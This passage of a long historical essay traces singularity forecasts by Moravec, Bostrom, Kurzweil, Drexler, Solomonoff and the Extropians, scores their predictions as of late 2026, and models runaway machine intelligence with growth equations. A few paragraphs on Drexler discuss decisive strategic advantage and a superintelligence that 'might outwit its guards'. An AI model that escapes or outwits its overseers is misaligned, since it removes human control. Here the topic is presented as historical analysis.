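Bostrom treated software as a separate problem and hoped to solve it by copying the brain's own principles. Much of the cortex seems to be general-purpose. In one experiment, scientists redirected visual signals in newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and it learned to respond to visual features. If the brain mostly organises itself through experience, programmers would need to discover only its starting structure and its rules for learning. Bostrom's "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough by about 2012. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had set out a case for superintelligence by 2033, not a forecast, and put the probability below 50 per cent.

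### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil added a theory of why the trend that Moravec had extended would continue. In *Turing's Prophecy*, the text of a 1995 talk, Kurzweil (2001) claimed that the computers and calculators built since 1890 form an essentially straight line on a logarithmic chart. The line ran through punched-card machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil therefore counted Moore's law as the fifth paradigm of exponential growth in computing.

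Kurzweil accepted that each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. In his law of accelerating returns, he argued that a new technology takes over as the old one flattens, producing a "cascade of S-curves", a phrase of his quoted by Fisher and Severini, with each curve steeper than the last. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he attributed this acceleration to technology building on itself. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, whereas computers now work out many details of the next generation's design.

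Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, complained that people expect the future to resemble the present. By then he also believed that the rate of exponential growth was itself growing exponentially. Moravec's figures give this some support. In them, computing per dollar rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, doubling every four years, and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, doubling every two. On a logarithmic chart, this growth curves upward, unlike the straight line in Kurzweil's 1995 talk.

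Kurzweil (2001) concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate when he wrote. The figure follows from his belief, repeated in *Reinventing humanity*, that the rate of major technological shifts doubles every decade. If the first decade of the century runs at twice the starting rate, the second at four times and the tenth at 1,024 times, the total is 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. With smooth growth, the total is closer to 15,000. Neither number can be tested, because nobody has a unit for measuring a year of progress.

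Kurzweil's dates are easier to test. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his repeated claim that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". He dates the singularity to 2045, when he expects people to merge with their machines and multiply their intelligence a billionfold. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he estimated that one brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, and ten billion brains 10²⁶. He expected $1,000 to buy one brain's worth of computing by about 2020 and all of humanity's by the mid-2040s. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computers, it would add a billion times today's human intelligence each year.

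Computing per dollar would have to double 33 times to go from the equivalent of one human brain to that of ten billion. Doing this in 25 years would require a doubling every nine months on average. At Moore's rate of one doubling every two years, it would take until about 2086. The 2045 date therefore depends on the rate of growth itself rising, which is the most doubtful part of Kurzweil's law.

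### Curves, milestones and software

Kurzweil also applied the law to the whole of history, from the origin of life to the personal computer, by plotting the time between major events against how long ago they happened. Critics objected that the acceleration in the plot came from the choice of events. For example, if a historian lists milestones 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago because people remember recent events in more detail, each gap is half the one before, and the chart shows acceleration towards the present day. A historian in 1700 who chose events the same way would have found the same acceleration, leading to a singularity in 1700.

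Kurzweil responded to the charge that he had picked milestones to suit himself by plotting fifteen lists from different scientists and reference works in *The Singularity Is Near*. All of them showed a similar trend. Using other people's lists is a good answer to that charge, but it does not rule out a bias towards recent events that all the compilers shared.

The curve for computing has a firmer basis, because engineers can measure speed and price. But the software engineer Luu, in *futurist predictions*, argues that Kurzweil derived his ever-steeper growth by fitting a curve to the record of silicon chips plus one very old point from before silicon. Engineers at the time widely expected the period of rapid growth to end, because they knew that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the same gains in speed. Kurzweil missed this because he studied the shape of the curve and not its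 causes.

Luu gives a clearer example from medicine. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would grow by more than a year every year. On that forecast, anyone who survived until then could expect to live indefinitely. According to Luu, life expectancy grew by about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029.

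The other main objection was that fast hardware is not enough to produce a mind. Hanson agreed that faster computers had improved chess and speech recognition, but said many researchers had deliberately chosen problems where they believed the obstacle was a lack of knowledge, which extra speed would not fix. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations a second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. He conceded that if a few researchers were given enormous computing power overnight, other bottlenecks would appear.

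Kurzweil replied in 2005 that scientists would obtain the software by scanning the brain and working out how it functions. He added that the design could not be impossibly complicated, because the human genome contains less than a billion bytes. Moravec had argued similarly in 1998 that a few billion bits of genome cannot specify the connections of 100 billion neurons one by one, so most of the brain's detail must come from learning. This makes a learning machine more plausible, but it gives no date for one. The curve shows when the hardware will be cheap, but the forecaster has to guess how much longer the rest will take.

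### The dates scored

Moravec's hardware forecasts were fairly accurate. He predicted in *Mind Children* that $10 million would buy 10 trillion operations a second before 2010. He later reported that Virginia Tech had done it in 2004, with 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about $6 million. His 1998 forecast for home computers also came roughly true. The RTX 4090, a graphics card Nvidia launched in 2022 for $1,599 (about $900 in 1998 money), performs some 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second, though it is more specialised than the computers Moravec had in mind. The same card is about 125 times slower than the computer Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy by 2020.

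The table also includes predictions by the Extropians, a mostly libertarian transhumanist movement from California. In 1995 seven of them, including Eric Drexler, estimated when people would have indefinite lifespans and when self-reproducing machines would consume asteroids.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 and 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine in 1978; later, more likely than not by 2000 | Wrong |
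| Vinge, 1993 | Means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023; surprised if it arises before 2005 or after 2030 | No such intelligence by 2023; the 2030 limit is still open |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10 trillion operations a second for $10 million before 2010 | Right |
| Moravec, 1998 | 100 trillion in a home computer before 2030 | Roughly right, and early |
| Moravec, 1999 | Person-sized robots for almost any simple chore by 2010; robots with human intellect by 2040 | First wrong, second open |
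| Bostrom, 1998 | Supercomputers at 10¹⁴ in 2004–2008 and 10¹⁷ in 2015–2024 | Right: Blue Gene/L in 2005, Summit in 2018 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Enough neuroscience to imitate the brain by about 2012 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Life expectancy rising by over a year each year by 2011 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil | AI that can do everything a person can by 2029; singularity in 2045 | Open |
| Extropians, 1995 | Indefinite lifespans; self-reproducing asteroid miners | Neither exists |

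Forecasts about computers did better than forecasts about the human body and space, partly because the chip industry treated its past rate of improvement as a target and spent what was needed to meet it. Nothing comparable drove the trend in human lifespans.

### Who marks Kurzweil's predictions?

People have graded Kurzweil's many short-term predictions, and the grades vary widely. According to Wikipedia (2018), Kurzweil counted 89 of 108 predictions as entirely correct by the end of 2009. He called another 13 "essentially correct", meaning likely to come true within a few years. He judged three partly correct, two about ten years early and one wrong.

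Another popular figure, 86 per cent, comes from a count of 147 predictions, of which 115 were correct and 12 were off by a year or two. Luu graded the same list independently and arrived at 7 per cent.

Volunteers' ratings fall in between. For *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), volunteers rated the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2019 on a five-point scale, and judged more than half of them strongly wrong. In an earlier round, his ten-year predictions for 2009 had split about evenly between right and wrong, which the organiser considered pretty good.

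Much of the disagreement is about how strictly to read a forecast. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 computers would disappear, and glasses and contact lenses would write images directly onto people's retinas. A lenient grader might give some credit for a laboratory prototype, while a strict one would ask whether people were wearing them. Lateness also matters, because his larger argument depends on the dates. A prediction that comes true three years late may show good judgement about technology, but it is still wrong about the date. The volunteers' method seems the fairest of these, because Kurzweil had an interest in the result and Luu's figure depends on one strict reader's judgement.

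A commenter on *assessing kurzweil the results* noted that several software predictions for 2019, including live captions and translation apps that worked in ordinary conversation, had come true only in the last few years. The commenter doubted that anyone could have predicted them in 1999 just by extending the methods of the day. Silicon still dominated computing, although Kurzweil had expected carbon nanotube chips.

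### Where machines stand at the end of 2026

The dates for the most important forecasts, of machines that match people in every area, have not yet passed. In mathematics, AI has already exceeded most people's expectations. The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in the subject, was proved with AI in November 2026. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model then disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, with a computer-checked proof of the main result.

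AI agents also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner reports that AI translated a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

Results are different for ordinary professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and marked the results by hand against the standard it expects of its staff. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82. The models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

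A computer can check whether a proof is valid, but a good research report depends on judging what matters. The machines of 2026 do not meet Kurzweil's standard of doing everything that any human can do, even though no human mathematician can match some of their results.

Two founders of the AI company DeepMind expect human-level machines soon. *'It's Soon'* (Free Press Journal, October 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. That range ends in late 2029, the year Kurzweil predicted. Shane Legg gives a less demanding version, "minimal AGI", a 65% chance of arriving before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, November 2026). Both men know the technology well, but they also lead the effort to build it, so their agreement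 with Kurzweil is only limited evidence that he is right.

### The right date for the wrong reason

If human-level AI arrives around 2029, the early forecasters will have predicted the date correctly, though some will have been wrong about how it would happen.

Moravec's central claim, that AI improves as researchers get more computing power, has held up well. He also expected large computers at the factory to train programs under human supervision, and the makers to then copy the results into many smaller machines. Developers now build and distribute AI models in much the same way. In his 1998 exchange with Hanson, he wondered whether "Microsoft or someone else" might greatly increase the computing power available to its researchers.

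But he was wrong about the economics. He assumed that AI would have to wait until a computer as powerful as the brain cost $1,000, because nobody would spend millions on a machine to replace one worker. But companies spent billions, since one trained model can serve millions of people. His formula also estimates the cost of running a human-level machine, while much of the money has gone into training models. So it is partly a coincidence that capable AI arrived soon after home computers reached his target, and the timing does not confirm that the brain performs 100 trillion operations a second.

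Moravec also pictured human abilities as a landscape being flooded by the advance of computers. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands and was long submerged, theorem-proving and chess were in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the high peaks. Machines have kept gaining abilities as he predicted, but they became good at conversation while still lacking human dexterity. In 1999 he said it would count against his view if some skill still eluded robots once they had as much computing power as a brain. Dexterity is the obvious candidate, but he may have underestimated the brain's power, or robots may lack the huge supply of examples that writing provides for language.

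Bostrom and Kurzweil expected the software to come from studying the brain. Today's neural networks are loosely based on the brain, but developers train them mainly on human writing, using a method called backpropagation. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale well. Developers now use it to train networks with billions of adjustable connections. Hanson was also partly right about knowledge, since faster computers became much more useful once the internet supplied enough text to learn from.

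Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 could therefore come true without proving his law. A machine that can do everything a person can would show that enough computing, data and money were available by then, but not that each technology in history had to be followed by a faster one, or that computing per dollar will double every nine months until 2045.

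## Who were the transhumanists of the 1980s and 1990s, and what did they want?

Hardly anyone in the 1980s and 1990s made a living thinking about machines smarter than people. The ideas of Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil spread largely through one email list and a few small organisations, most of them in California. Members wanted to live indefinitely and become more intelligent, and many also wanted much less government. They were mostly confident that technology would give them these things, but less sure what to do about its dangers.

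### Drexler's molecular machines

Eric Drexler, who disagreed with Vinge about confining superhuman machines, gave the transhumanists their most concrete picture of the future. He pointed out in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that every technology from chipped flint to silicon chips had handled atoms trillions at a time, and argued that engineers would learn to place them with molecular precision. He took ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, as proof that programmable molecular machines can work, because they read instructions from a strand of RNA and link molecules in the order it specifies. He expected engineers to start by designing proteins, use those to make sturdier machines, and eventually build an "assembler" that could make almost anything, including another assembler.

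Self-copying would make the assemblers' products cheap, because people would have to build only the first assembler, but it would also make accidents far worse. In one of Drexler's examples, a replicator copies itself in 1,000 seconds and every copy does the same. In ten hours, 36 doublings would turn one machine into about 69 billion, and within two days the copies would outweigh the Earth if they did not run out of raw materials first. A replicator that needed a bottle of special chemicals would run out almost at once, but one that could feed on living things might keep multiplying. Enthusiasts called this danger the "gray goo" problem.

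Part of the forecast has come true. In 1986 nobody could reliably design a large protein from scratch, but Drexler thought designing proteins to fold predictably was easier than predicting how natural ones fold. Scientists have since learned to do both. David Baker won half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the other half for predicting protein shapes with AI.

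Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that such machines were impossible. Bostrom judged in 2005 that no published critique had found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning, though this left open how hard assemblers would be to build. Drexler became less worried about gray goo. Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) announced a paper in which he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular factories would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves.

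### A lead of one day

Artificial intelligence was part of Drexler's argument from the start. He expected AI systems to take over engineering design, and considered what would happen if they could do a million years' worth of human engineers' work in one year. He called the first group to combine such a system with assemblers the leading force, and thought it would probably have an overwhelming military advantage for a while.

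Vinge assumed in 1993 that nobody could enforce a worldwide ban on such technology. Drexler had already given two reasons. First, a treaty can define and forbid nuclear weapons because they need rare isotopes. Nanotechnology and AI, however, would develop from ordinary biochemistry and computing in small steps, each with medical, military or economic benefits, so governments would have no obvious place to stop. Second, inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot see microscopic replicators or software, and could never rule out "some hacker in a basement". The second reason has so far been less true of AI, because developers have needed huge data centres to train the strongest systems.

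Drexler rejected most of the alternatives too. He argued that protest movements could halt research only where people were able to protest, which would give the lead to more repressive states. An all-out secret programme might frighten the Soviet Union into attacking before the work was finished. A balance of power would not last, because with replicators or advanced AI "a lag of a single day could be fatal". Even sharing everything would not make the two sides safe, because either could still strike first, like one of two evenly matched gunmen with weapons drawn.

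His own plan was for the democracies to keep a lead "comfortable enough for us to proceed with caution". They would work in sealed laboratories, keep some details secret and delay the most dangerous advances while they built "active shields", automated defences that protect without threatening anyone. His Cold War example was a space-based system that could not be used to attack, because it would fire only at a massive flight of missiles, whichever side had launched them. A shield against gray goo would work more like an immune system, with machines that look for dangerous replicators and destroy them.

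This plan has a gap. Drexler himself argued that nobody can tell how close a hidden rival is to a breakthrough, so the leading force could never be sure that its lead was comfortable. It would always have a reason to hurry, and so would any rival that had read about the plan. Drexler was more open about another danger, that the leading force would hold "a concentration of power greater than any in history". He hoped that public scrutiny and checks and balances would restrain it.

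Later writers on AI often made the same argument about a self-improving machine instead of an assembler. One breakthrough would give a single group decisive power, so rivals would race to reach it, and nobody could learn by trial and error from a mistake that spread across the planet in days. Gray goo has no plans, so a strong enough shield would contain it, but a superintelligence might outwit its guards. Drexler thought that AI systems could control other AI systems, which only helps if people can trust the ones in control. The argument depends on the breakthrough being abrupt. If new abilities arrive gradually and several groups have them, a one-day lead gives little advantage.

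The argument did not depend on who the rivals were. In 1986 Drexler worried about the Soviet Union. Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of the 1991 book *Unbounding the Future*, imagines a race with Japan first, Europe second and the United States third. In this scenario, military strategists simulate nanotechnology wars on their computers and "come away shaken".

Drexler and Christine Peterson, then his wife, founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare people for these technologies. He had written that nanotechnology would eventually seize public attention, and that people would have a better chance if they had worked out "a sound set of ideas" by then. The institute still quotes this passage when it explains its origins. Its early newsletter suggests who was reading. One issue (Foresight Institute, 1988) covered molecular machines, hypertext publishing and research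 on "biostasis", another word for cryonics, and promised an article on AI in the next issue. Not all outsiders were impressed, and Whole Earth Review (1990) referred to a "cult of Nanotechnology" with *Engines of Creation* as its manifesto.

### The Extropians

Foresight was preparing for one technology, but the Extropians wanted to overcome every limit on human life. Their founder, Max More, was born Max O'Connor and grew up in Bristol. He told the Ottawa Citizen (1995) that the 1970s had been a miserable decade in which "everyone thought the world was going to end". While at Oxford in the 1980s he became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American cryonics organisation, and he later founded its British counterpart. He then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy. He said he chose his new surname because his goal was "always to improve, never to be static".

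Max More met Tom Bell, another graduate student, who wrote under the name T. O. Morrow, in Los Angeles. In 1988 they started a magazine called *Extropy*, a word they used as the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. *The Subculture*, an online history of the movement, puts the first print run at fifty copies. According to Reboil's index of the magazine, also titled *Extropy*, it ran for 17 issues, until 1996. It covered robots and nanotechnology from its second issue, in which More reviewed Moravec's *Mind Children* and wrote a column of nanotechnology news.

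More and Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes its five conferences as the first explicitly transhumanist ones (*Ben Goertzel Interviews Max More*, 2010). Bostrom thinks the institute's email list mattered more, because many people first came across transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s.

The Extropians' other interests also appealed to them because each let people do without an authority they would normally have to trust. Cryonics offered people whom doctors had declared dead a chance of surviving until somebody built machines like Drexler's, which might repair the damage done by freezing. Hal Finney, a programmer, wrote in *Extropy* about digital cash. In the scheme he described, a bank signs an electronic coin without seeing its serial number. When a shop later deposits the coin, the bank can check that it is genuine and unspent but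 cannot tell which customer spent it, so customers don't have to trust the bank with a record of every purchase. Robin Hanson used the magazine to propose betting markets on disputed questions, as an alternative to relying on a panel of experts. If people will pay 30 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar should a claim prove true, the price implies a 30 per cent chance that the claim is true.

### Dynamic optimism

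More set out the movement's values in *The Extropian Principles*, a short document that he revised repeatedly. The 1996 version listed boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order, which members remembered as "BEST DO IT SO". Spontaneous order, an idea associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, means patterns, like market prices, that emerge from many people's separate decisions without anyone planning them.

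Dynamic optimism meant acting on positive expectations while avoiding both blind faith and pessimism. In *Re: Extropian Principles 3.0*, More (1998) wrote that he chose the word "dynamic" to rule out a "sit-back-and-wait kind of optimism". But such optimists tend to treat any danger as an engineering problem. The Observer (1995) summed up the Extropian attitude to the hole in the ozone layer as "Don't worry. We'll fix it."

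The transhumanists had some reason to distrust warnings. *Extropianism* (Munafo, 2025) presents the movement as a response to the "doomsayers" of the 1960s and 1970s. Paul Ehrlich, for example, predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would soon starve. Munafo, who began the page in the 1990s as a supporter, argues that such forecasts failed because they left out technological progress. But his own example of American air pollution weakens the case for distrusting warnings, because a warning that leads people to prevent the harm looks like a false alarm afterwards. He notes that new laws helped reduce the pollution, as did technology that people developed because they disliked it.

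Libertarian politics encouraged the same reaction. In 1997 the Extropy Institute listed "living free of state control" among the magazine's subjects. People who saw governments as one of the main obstacles to progress had a further reason to dislike the idea of a danger that only governments could manage. Max More later turned this attitude into a policy rule, the proactionary principle, as an alternative to the precautionary principle.

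Drexler's plan did not fit this outlook well, because it relied on powerful institutions, secrecy and deliberate delay, none of which is spontaneous. The Extropians seem to have adopted his machines more readily than his strategy. In *Active Shield Concepts*, Meyering (1999) asked the list what an active shield was, and Robert Bradbury had to answer from memory. His reply, *Re: Active Shield Concepts* (Bradbury, 1999), described a soft fabric that becomes as strong as steel when something sharp strikes it, and perhaps a swarm of tiny robots around the wearer's body. Drexler had meant a defence for whole countries or the whole planet. One hurried reply is weak evidence of what other subscribers thought, but a shield that each person could buy suited the list's politics much better than Drexler's did.

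### Arguments on the list

Bostrom remembers Finney, Anders Sandberg, Alexander Chislenko and Hanson (who collected the 1998 comments on Vinge) as some of the more thoughtful regulars in these circles. He says the quality of the posts varied, "putting it mildly", but that the best discussions were far ahead of anything in print.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught 17-year-old from Chicago, was already arguing in 1996 that computing power would soon become infinite. His argument went like this:

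1. Computer power doubles every two years.
2. Once computers do the research themselves, it doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the researchers experience them.
3. After the first doubling the researchers think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on.
4. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which adds up to four years.

"Mathematically, I believe it's called a 'singularity'," he wrote. Another subscriber, Leitl (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, rejected the first step. He thought computing had already reached "the saturation zone", because memory was hardly getting faster and bloated software used up the engineers' gains in speed. He added that the technological singularity was different from a mathematical one, and was only a fuzzy picture of a world too changed to predict.

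Leitl was wrong about saturation, since computers became vastly more powerful over the next thirty years, but he was right that memory would be a bottleneck, and designers of AI chips still struggle with it. The second step is weaker than the first because it assumes that progress needs only thought. If every doubling also needed at least three months of factory construction, computing power would grow extremely fast but never become infinite.

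Other Extropians found a singularity in the growth of the human population. Munafo gives a formula in which the population equals about 200 billion divided by the number of years left until 2027. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising and the formula reaches infinity in 2027. For 1998 the formula gives 6.9 billion people, not far above the true figure of about 6 billion. For 2026 it gives 200 billion, but the actual population is a little over 8 billion. Munafo also reports that in 1998 several forecasting methods pointed to a singularity about thirty years away, and that in 2014 it was still forecast to be about thirty years away.

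### A more sober version

The Extropians moderated their language as they became better known. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1992) called for more "personal power" and "infinite existence". By 1996 the document referred to "effectiveness" and "advancing without end". In September 1998, More asked the Extropians' mailing list to comment on a draft with seven principles and said he wanted the style to feel "more sober" (*Extropian Principles 3.0*, 1998).

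The discussion that followed was largely about how political the movement should sound. Fabulich (1998), in *Re: Extropian Principles 3.0*, was tired of explaining "dynamic optimism" and preferred "Critical Optimism". More suggested and adopted "Practical Optimism". He also considered changing "Self-Ownership" to "Personal Autonomy" because ownership was mainly a political idea. In October, More announced that he had replaced "Spontaneous Order" with "Open Society". The new principle still opposed authoritarian control and favoured spreading power widely, but a social democrat could accept it.

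Some members missed the old version. In *v2.5 vs v3.0*, Walker (2000) wrote that she had been chanting her favourite principles for years and found the new ones redundant and boring. She urged the list to reread the older text, which she said had enough "GRIT". In *Re: v2.5 vs v3.0*, Yudkowsky (2000) replied that he cared about the same qualities and invited her to read his own Singularitarian Principles. He signed the message as a research fellow of the Singularity Institute, which he had helped to found that year.

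### Respectability or speed

Transhumanists who wanted something different from the Extropians could join the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded early in 1998 for transhumanists of every political persuasion. Bostrom writes that they also wanted a more academically respectable movement, free of the "cultishness" that some critics saw in earlier gatherings. Pearce himself wanted to abolish suffering in humans and other animals by redesigning their brains, a goal that had little to do with the Extropians' support for free markets.

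The association kept some ties to the Extropians. More and Sandberg both contributed to its founding statement of transhumanist ideas, a long list of questions and answers, and more than fifty people commented on drafts. But a second founding document, the Transhumanist Declaration, gave danger more prominence than the Extropian Principles had. The Declaration said it would be tragic if needless prohibitions kept people from the benefits of technology, but also if intelligent life died out in a disaster or war involving advanced technologies. The association started a scholarly journal, adopted a constitution after 2001, and had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries when Bostrom wrote his history.

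Yudkowsky wanted the singularity to come quickly. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) announced a new email list for people who wanted to reach it "as fast as possible". Mark Potts, an early contributor to *Extropy*, had coined the word "singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the singularity, but Yudkowsky used it for people who were trying to bring one about. He described the Extropians as extremely intelligent people "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock", but reported three complaints about their list: it had too little practical discussion, too many poor posts, and nobody with the resources to do anything.

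He planned to approve each member of the new list himself. He thought the movement had plenty of brains but not enough money, so he would hold poor enthusiasts to strict standards but relax them for "any random millionaire" who might be interested. He also excluded discussion of ethics and of "whether a future is desirable in principle". Members could briefly cite a moral principle against a specific proposal, but for anything longer he sent them back to the Extropians. This was a sensible way to keep a working group on topic, but it excluded the question of whether a superintelligence would be good for people, which he later made his main work.

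Around 2001 he started another list, SL4, where people were welcome to discuss superintelligence. The name referred to level four, the top of his scale of "future shock levels", which ran from everyday technology at level zero to the singularity. Newcomers could tell from the name that nobody on the list would stop to defend nanotechnology or uploading, which were only level three.

### Who influenced whom

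Surviving documents prove some links between these people. Moravec reviewed *Engines of Creation* in *Technology Review* (Moravec, 1986, *Book Review*), Max More reviewed Moravec, and Vinge answered Drexler by name. A dated post also shows that its author had an idea by that date, and a reply shows that at least one other person had read the post.

But a post doesn't prove that its author thought of the idea first, or show what the many subscribers who never posted learned from reading the list. People also talked at conferences and in private. The best-known web archive of the Extropians list starts in 1996, several years after the list did, so it lacks the earliest debates. The magazine was almost lost too. Deku-shrub, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, pieced together most of the early issues after the institute's website became slow and broken.

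Memoirs fill some of the gaps, but the people who wrote them have reputations to consider. Bostrom, for example, was a founder of one of the organisations his history covers. In a comment on Roots of Progress, a newsletter about technological progress, More wrote that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had taken part in the Extropian discussions, which is easy to confirm. He also wrote that Finney and several other Extropians created Bitcoin. Finney did receive the first bitcoin payment, and Nick Szabo and Wei Dai, also from these circles, had proposed similar currencies earlier, but nobody has established who invented Bitcoin.

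Other stories are wrong. *The Subculture* names the physicist Richard Feynman as a subscriber to *Extropy*, but he died in February 1988, before the first issue appeared that autumn.

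## Would machine intelligence run away, and how fast would the world change?

Correctly predicting when machines would reach human-level intelligence would still leave open what happened next. In 1998 Vinge thought a very hard takeoff was most likely. Max More, who shared many of his hopes, expected the practical difficulties of research and business to spread the change over years or decades. Their disagreement depends largely on whether intelligence gets easier or harder to improve as it rises, and a short equation can show how much this affects the outcome.

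### The growth equation

Let I be the intelligence of the best machines, measured so that doubling I doubles their ability to do research. If the machines do the work of improving themselves, a simple formula for their progress is

dI/dt = k·I^(1+a)

The left-hand side is the speed at which I grows. The constant k sets the general pace, and a describes how each gain affects the next. If a is zero, I grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year, like savings at a fixed interest rate. If a is above zero, the percentage rises as the machines improve. Growth is then hyperbolic, and the formula reaches infinity at time 1/(a·k·I₀^a), where I₀ is the starting level. If a is below zero, the machines keep improving but the percentage falls.

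Suppose I starts at 1 and first doubles after two years. If a = 1, then k is ¼, so the formula reaches infinity after 1 ÷ (1 × ¼ × 1), or four years. The table compares this with three other values of a.

| a | Years taken by successive doublings | Level after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 … | Infinite after 4 years |
| 0.1 | 2, 1.87, 1.74, 1.62 … | About 65,000, and infinite after about 30 years |
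| 0 | 2, 2, 2, 2 … | 1,024 |
| −1 | 2, 4, 8, 16 … | 11 |

Some of these cases would be hard to tell apart from early measurements. When *a* is 0.1, the first three doublings take 5.6 years, compared with 6 years when *a* is zero, even though only the curve with *a* at 0.1 reaches infinity in a finite time.

No real machine can become infinitely intelligent, so something missing from the equation, such as a shortage of electricity or chips, must limit growth by the date when the equation reaches infinity. Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, made this point about Vinge's singularity in 1998, when he wrote that some resistance is always present. But the world would be very different if that resistance began at twice human ability rather than a million times, and the equation cannot predict where it will begin.

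Yudkowsky's 1996 series, with doublings after two years, one year, six months and so on, is the case a = 1. He posted it in answer to Hanson, who had argued that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step. In the equation, a would then be negative. Yudkowsky replied that the difficulty didn't matter, because "recursive Moore's Law" would outrun any task. Hanson answered the next day that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had yet to show why it should double every two subjective years.

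Yudkowsky also used the series in an essay passage that the blogger Laurel Papworth quotes, putting in figures for computing speed and the brain to arrive at 2021. By September 1998 he no longer defended it as a forecast. In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (1998), he called it an illustration of positive feedback and accepted that nothing justified assuming the same doubling time for ever.

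He still expected something faster. He thought that with a computer as powerful as the brain and a project the size of the Manhattan Project, he could produce a superhuman scientist within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. He relied on Drexler's assurances about nanotechnology for the speed of the machinery, and he admitted that he knew nobody who understood every field well enough to project the whole curve.

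### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff published a more careful version of the same argument eleven years before Yudkowsky posted his. Solomonoff was an American pioneer of the mathematics of machine learning who had attended the 1956 Dartmouth summer meeting that launched AI as a field. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) considered what would happen once a machine could do the work of a computer scientist and people could buy copies of it.

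He used two equations in which c is the size of the computer science community, counting machines as well as people, and x is the amount of computing that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R measures how much people spend on machines each year.

1. dc/dt = R·x. The community grows by the number of machines that the money buys.
2. d(ln x)/dt = A·c. Computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the community.

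Together they give dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. The squared term makes this behave like the case a = 1, so c reaches infinity at a finite date, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point". He set A at 0.1733 because the cost of computing was halving every four years with the community at its existing size.

The date of the infinity point depends surprisingly little on spending. If R is 1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community, the infinity point comes after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it comes after 11 years, and with a hundredth after a little over 21. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long because most of the growth comes from the machines making one another cheaper.

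Solomonoff guessed that a computer as powerful as the brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand of them would have cost $100 billion then, but only $100 million by 2025 if prices kept falling at the same rate. With spending of $10 million a year from then on, the infinity point would come about 11 years later, around 2036.

He warned that infinities of this kind in science usually show that the equations have stopped being valid. He predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. Even that would be like receiving relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear power, lasers, digital computers and the rest of a century's advances in a single year.

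The second equation is the doubtful one. According to the economic review that Thorstad cites, keeping chips improving at the same pace took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. If Solomonoff's equation were right, that extra effort should have made chips improve eighteen times as fast. In an afterthought to the paper, he suggested why machines might do better than people. Scientists can exchange ideas only through the narrow channel of language, whereas the parts of one large machine could share everything they know. He therefore expected a machine n times as large to produce much more than n times as much science. He may be right, but this advantage would have to make up for an eighteenfold shortfall.

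### The day the population became infinite

The most famous hyperbolic forecast was about people. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958:

N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

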